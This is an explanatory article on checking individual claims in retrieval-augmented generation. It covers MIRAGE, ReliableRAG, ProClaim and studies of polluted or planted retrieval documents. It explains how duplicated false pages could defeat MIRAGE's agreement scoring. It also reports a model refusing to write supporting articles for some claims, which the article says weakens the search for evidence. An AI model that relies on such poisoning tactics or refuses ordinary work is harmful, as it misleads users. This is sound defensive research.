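After a system removes duplicate reports, the one report left from each source may still be false. The system can also check each claim in a report separately, rejecting a false date while keeping the correct statements around it.

### Splitting, searching and judging

To check the answer "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan", a system first splits it into a claim about the date and a claim about the place, then searches for evidence on each. It compares each claim with the evidence using natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies one text as supporting another, contradicting it or doing neither. The words "born in Petoskey in 1916" support the claim about the place but don't settle the date, because they leave out the month and day. A passage that gives the year as 1961 contradicts the date.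 The system then keeps supported claims, revises or drops contradicted ones, and drops or flags the rest.

Some claims are hard to split. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced a widely used score for long answers, warns that confirming the parts of a long claim may not confirm the whole. For example, evidence of a drought and evidence of a famine don't establish that the drought caused the famine.

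A system can check the retrieved passages before generation or the answer afterwards. Checking the passages can keep false claims from reaching the generator, but it misses errors the generator adds. Checking the answer can catch those errors, but it won't show that a true fact is missing because a false passage displaced it.

Errors build up over a long answer. If a checker is right on each claim 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all ten claims in an answer correctly with probability

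0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If errors are independent, a checker that judges each claim correctly 90% of the time will get all ten claims in an answer right about 35% of the time. To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would have to be right on each claim about 99% of the time. In practice errors tend to occur together, for instance when one false page bears on several claims. That raises the chance of getting all ten right above 35%, but it also means the checker tends to make several mistakes at once when it fails.

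The same checker also removes correct content. If nine of the ten claims are true, it rejects an average of 0.9 true claims and 0.9 false ones, so half of the claims it removes are true.

### A graph of claims and a gate

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, check passages before generation by looking for agreement between them. Their system, MIRAGE, retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim. An NLI model compares sentences from different passages, which produces a graph of claims joined by links of support or contradiction. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against up to eight of the claims, by adding words such as "myth", "dispute" and "retraction" to the claim. Each claim gets the score

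s = log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r,

where n is the number of claims that support it, t is a rating of the website (0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.5 for an ordinary .com site, 0.2 for a forum), and r is the passage's retrieval score as a share of the highest one. MIRAGE adds up the scores and the strengths of the support links, subtracts the strengths of the contradictions, and removes claims as long as this raises the total.

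A gate then passes the remaining claims to the generator if they come from at least two web domains and no more than 98% of the links between those claims are contradictions. Otherwise MIRAGE discards all the evidence and tells the model to answer from parametric knowledge.

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite clean passages in four ways.

| Kind of pollution | Change | Example |
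|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Alters one checkable fact | Moves the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva |
| Conflicting | Contradicts a key fact | Dates the signing of the UN Charter to 1950 instead of 1945 |
| Misleading | Selects or frames facts to suggest a wrong conclusion | Describes the offences of the hacker Kevin Mitnick as minor |
| Fabricated | Invents details | Calls the America's Cup trophy the "Silver Cup" and dates it to 1820 |

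The Mitnick passage also gives his prison term as three years instead of five and gets the year of his death wrong. If this passage is typical, the test shows little about text that misleads without containing a false sentence.

The next table averages results over four sets of questions that need long answers. The score rises with the share of an answer's claims that Google results support and, up to a typical length, with the number of supported claims.

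| Model | No retrieval | Clean, RAG | Clean, MIRAGE | Half polluted, RAG | Half polluted, MIRAGE | All polluted, RAG | All polluted, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

The gate let evidence through for 87.2% of the questions when the passages were clean, 48.6% when half the passages were polluted and none when all were polluted. The last column therefore contains only answers from parametric knowledge. These score two to three points above the no-retrieval baseline, but Eletter and colleagues caution that the fallback prompt differs from the baseline's because it asks the model to be open about uncertainty and avoid speculation. An operator who switched off retrieval would do about as well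 in this condition. The fallback also works only because the models could answer many of the questions from training, which they could not do for news that postdates their training.

Still, knowing when to switch off retrieval is useful. With GPT-4o-mini, none of ten other methods, including RobustRAG and MADAM-RAG, beat the model without retrieval on any of the four sets once half the passages were polluted.

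The gate blocked every fully polluted set, which is surprising because the polluted passages were rewrites of the clean ones, so they should have come from the same websites and passed the test for two domains. Yet removing that test lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on fully polluted passages from 78.0 to 57.3, whereas removing the contradiction test lowered it only to 74.2. One possible explanation is that the instructions for rewriting forbade web addresses in the text, and MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to a single "unknown" domain. If the rewrites lost their addresses, the gate was detecting a side effect of the rewriting rather than the falsehoods. Repeating the experiment with the original addresses attached would show whether this happened.

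### Scoring single facts and chaining them together

A sentence can still mix true and false statements, so *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into subject-relation-object triples, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934). The goal is to keep the true triples even when the document around them is unreliable.

In one of their examples, the question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as its mascot after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. Two Wikipedia pages contain the answer between them, while a planted document says that the deal was about Mickey Mouse. Before any question arrives, a language model rates the credibility of each triple from its own knowledge. ReliableRAG then scores each triple by

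0.4 · relevance + 0.6 · credibility.

If relevance and credibility both run from 0 to 1, a false triple with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.1 scores 0.42, and a true one with 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.82. A model picks one of the highest-scoring triples to start a chain. The chain becomes part of the next query, so a triple about the deal over Donald Duck leads to the triple about his creation year. The model stops when the chain is enough to answer the question. ReliableRAG builds several chains at once and gives the generator either the triples from the best five chains or the documents those triples came from.

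The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on three sets of 1,000 questions that require combining facts. "Known labels" means the researchers told the system which documents they had planted. In the rows with estimated scores, a model judged credibility. Every row except the first includes one planted document per question.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
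|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Standard RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Credibility stated in the prompt, known labels | 48.4% | 30.7% | 20.1% |
| ReliableRAG with triples, known labels | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| Credibility stated in the prompt, estimated scores | 38.5% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG with triples, estimated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
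| ReliableRAG with documents, estimated scores | 32.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% |

With estimated scores, the realistic case, ReliableRAG with triples beat a simple credibility note in the prompt by 1.8 to 6.5 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. With known labels, ReliableRAG beat even standard RAG run without planted misinformation, by 22 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of its advantage must therefore come from combining facts well, which would help even without misinformation.

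Jiang and colleagues also planted more false documents per question, using Mistral 7B. They report that ReliableRAG lost little accuracy as the share of misinformation rose, whether it used known labels or estimated scores. With estimated scores, CrAM and a filter that excluded low-rated documents lost much more. On HotpotQA with known labels, the version of ReliableRAG that passes on documents improved slightly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it found true triples inside the planted documents, but they did not test this. The known labels applied to whole documents, so a true triple from a planted document would presumably have received a low score too.

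The ratings offer a more direct test. The model rated a triple from Wikipedia above one from a planted document about 67% of the time, and a whole Wikipedia document above a planted one 86% of the time. The 67% may understate how well the model rated triples, because some triples in planted documents are true and deserve a high rating. Checking this would require labeling each triple as true or false. Like CrAM's scores, the ratings are least useful for facts that are new to the model.

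### Support is not truth

Natural language inference (NLI) tests whether a text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. As an invented example, suppose an answer makes 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, all taken from its retrieved passages. A checker that compares the claims with those same passages will find support for all 100, even if it makes no mistakes. If the checker instead uses a separate collection that supports 75 of the true claims and two of the false ones, it will keep 77 claims, of which 97% are true, and reject five true ones. The improvement from 80% to 97% comes entirely from the separate collection.

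Copies can defeat a checker that looks for agreement, as MIRAGE's formula shows. Suppose four .com sites print the same false sentence, Wikipedia has the correct one, and all five are equally relevant, with r = 1. Each false sentence is supported by the other three and scores log 4 + 0.25 + 0.3 ≈ 1.94. The true sentence has no support and scores 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75. Because it contradicts the other four, keeping it adds 0.75 to the total but subtracts up to 4, so MIRAGE removes it. The search for counter-evidence may find the Wikipedia sentence again and add a contradiction to each copy. There would then be four contradictions and six links of support, so contradictions would make up 40% of the total, far below the gate's limit of 98%. The generator would therefore still receive the false sentence from four domains.

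Removing the copies first would reverse the result, and the Wikipedia sentence would win by 0.75 to 0.55. But if the passages contained nothing else, only one domain would remain, and the gate would discard the true sentence too.

The way MIRAGE selects sentences to compare also favours copies. To save time, it compares two sentences only if they share at least 62% of the words in the shorter one. Copies easily meet this condition, but a second reporter's account of the same event in different words may not. The pollution test could not expose this problem because GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so the falsehoods would match only by chance. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy.

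Research on automated fact-checking has mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the evidence is trustworthy, as *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out. The *GPE* (2026) benchmark instead puts poisoned documents in the checker's evidence pool. Its verdicts include "uncertain", for cases where the evidence is thin or highly conflicting. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends that agents consult databases of earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims are often repeated. These databases give the checker a separate source of evidence for old rumours, but not for new claims.

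### How much searching a verdict needs

A separate collection helps only if the checker searches it well. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested this on claims that expert curators of scientific databases had accepted or rejected. On 406 claims from molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, and 52.2% when it read five retrieved abstracts. The model often treated a lack of support as a refutation. A RAG system that made this mistake would delete true claims because few pages discuss them.

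Ai and colleagues then built ProClaim, which searches in rounds and records facts from each paper, along with their source and whether they support the claim. A separate judge component decides when the record is sufficient. ProClaim agreed with the experts on about 78% of the same claims.

When the agent stopped mattered more than how many rounds it used. On 200 claims from five databases, agreement with the experts was 77% when a trained judge decided when to stop and 65% when the agent was prompted to use all four rounds, although it averaged between two and four rounds either way. Claude agreed with the experts 77% of the time when it read the papers as a list of extracted facts, compared with 70% when it read the same papers as full texts and 65% as abstracts. Some subjects remained hard for ProClaim, which reached only 50% on the nuclear physics claims in this sample.

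A checker can find the evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces a checker's errors on claims for which evidence existed. When the checker searched a small store of selected evidence, it made 62 errors, and it had the complete evidence in 56 of them. With full collections it made 90 errors. In 65 of these, the collection lacked some of the evidence or the search missed it, and in 20 the evidence was complete. The two conditions define complete evidence somewhat differently. Across both conditions, a further validation step made 30 harmful changes to verdicts and 11 beneficial ones.

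The model's biases can also affect which documents are retrieved. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 8B writes an imaginary article about a claim and the retriever looks for similar text. They asked the model to write articles that supported, refuted or neutrally discussed each of 500 claims. Only 42% of the documents retrieved with either a supporting or a refuting article were retrieved with both. If the two lists were equally long, about four in ten documents on each were missing from the other.

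The verdicts hardly changed. Supporting articles raised the share of claims that the system labelled as supported by four percentage points, and the other two versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points. These are net changes, so some verdicts could have switched in opposite directions and cancelled out. The stability is reassuring, but the test covered only one small model and one store of evidence. If that store held mostly sound material, different searches could lead to the same verdict, which might not happen if it contained more misinformation.

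Bakke and Heggelund also found that the model refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, such as the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write refuting articles for only two. These refusals do little harm when the claim is false, but they weaken the search for supporting evidence when a controversial claim is true.

### True claims that mislead together

An answer can be false even if every claim in it passes a check. In the earlier example of the two Michael Jordans, an answer might say that Michael Jordan was born in 1963, won basketball titles and became a professor. A search will find support for each claim because each is true of one of the two men, but the claims are not all true of the same man. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that models produce such mixtures and that scores based on separate claims miss them.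 With a score that accounts for ambiguous names, the results of four open models fell by more than 10%.

Correct claims can also give a false account of the order or cause of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test set built from summaries of books and television episodes. A model rewrote the summaries so that each claim remained correct but the overall story was false. For example, a summary might include the claims that a man bought a gun and that his partner threatened him. It matters which happened first, but neither claim includes the order.

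Selective reporting is even harder to detect, because the missing facts aren't in the text. The sites that promoted candidates in the 2026 midterms linked to real voting records, so a claim-level check would probably have passed much of what they published. A checker could add claims about how the facts are connected to its list, for example that the athlete and the professor are the same person, or that the threat came before the purchase. To find omissions, it would have to search beyond the text for what a fair account should include.

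### Time and lost content

MIRAGE is cheap to run. A small local model compares claims 55 to 128 times per question on average, plus up to 24 times for counter-evidence, and the single call to GPT-4o-mini costs less than a twentieth of a cent. Eletter and colleagues do not report how long MIRAGE takes. Checking an answer after it is written usually takes more work, because each claim needs its own search. An answer with ten claims and five passages per claim needs ten searches and 50 comparisons before the user can read the answer.

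ReliableRAG rates triples in advance and gives the generator a short prompt, about 156 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 580 for standard RAG. Rating in advance suits a fixed archive, but on the open web a system would have to extract and rate the triples from each new page while the user waits.

The loss of correct content is easy to miss in average scores. MIRAGE's gate rejected the evidence for 12.8% of the questions with clean passages, but its average scores did not fall, partly because the models could answer many of those questions from training. They would not be able to do this for questions about a company's internal files.

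Eletter and colleagues also tried a check on the answer itself, which kept a claim from a RAG answer only if the model's answer without retrieval supported it. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.2 with this check and 81.2 when it answered without retrieval. Such a check removes some falsehoods, but it also deletes facts that the model can produce only with retrieval, which are the reason for using it.
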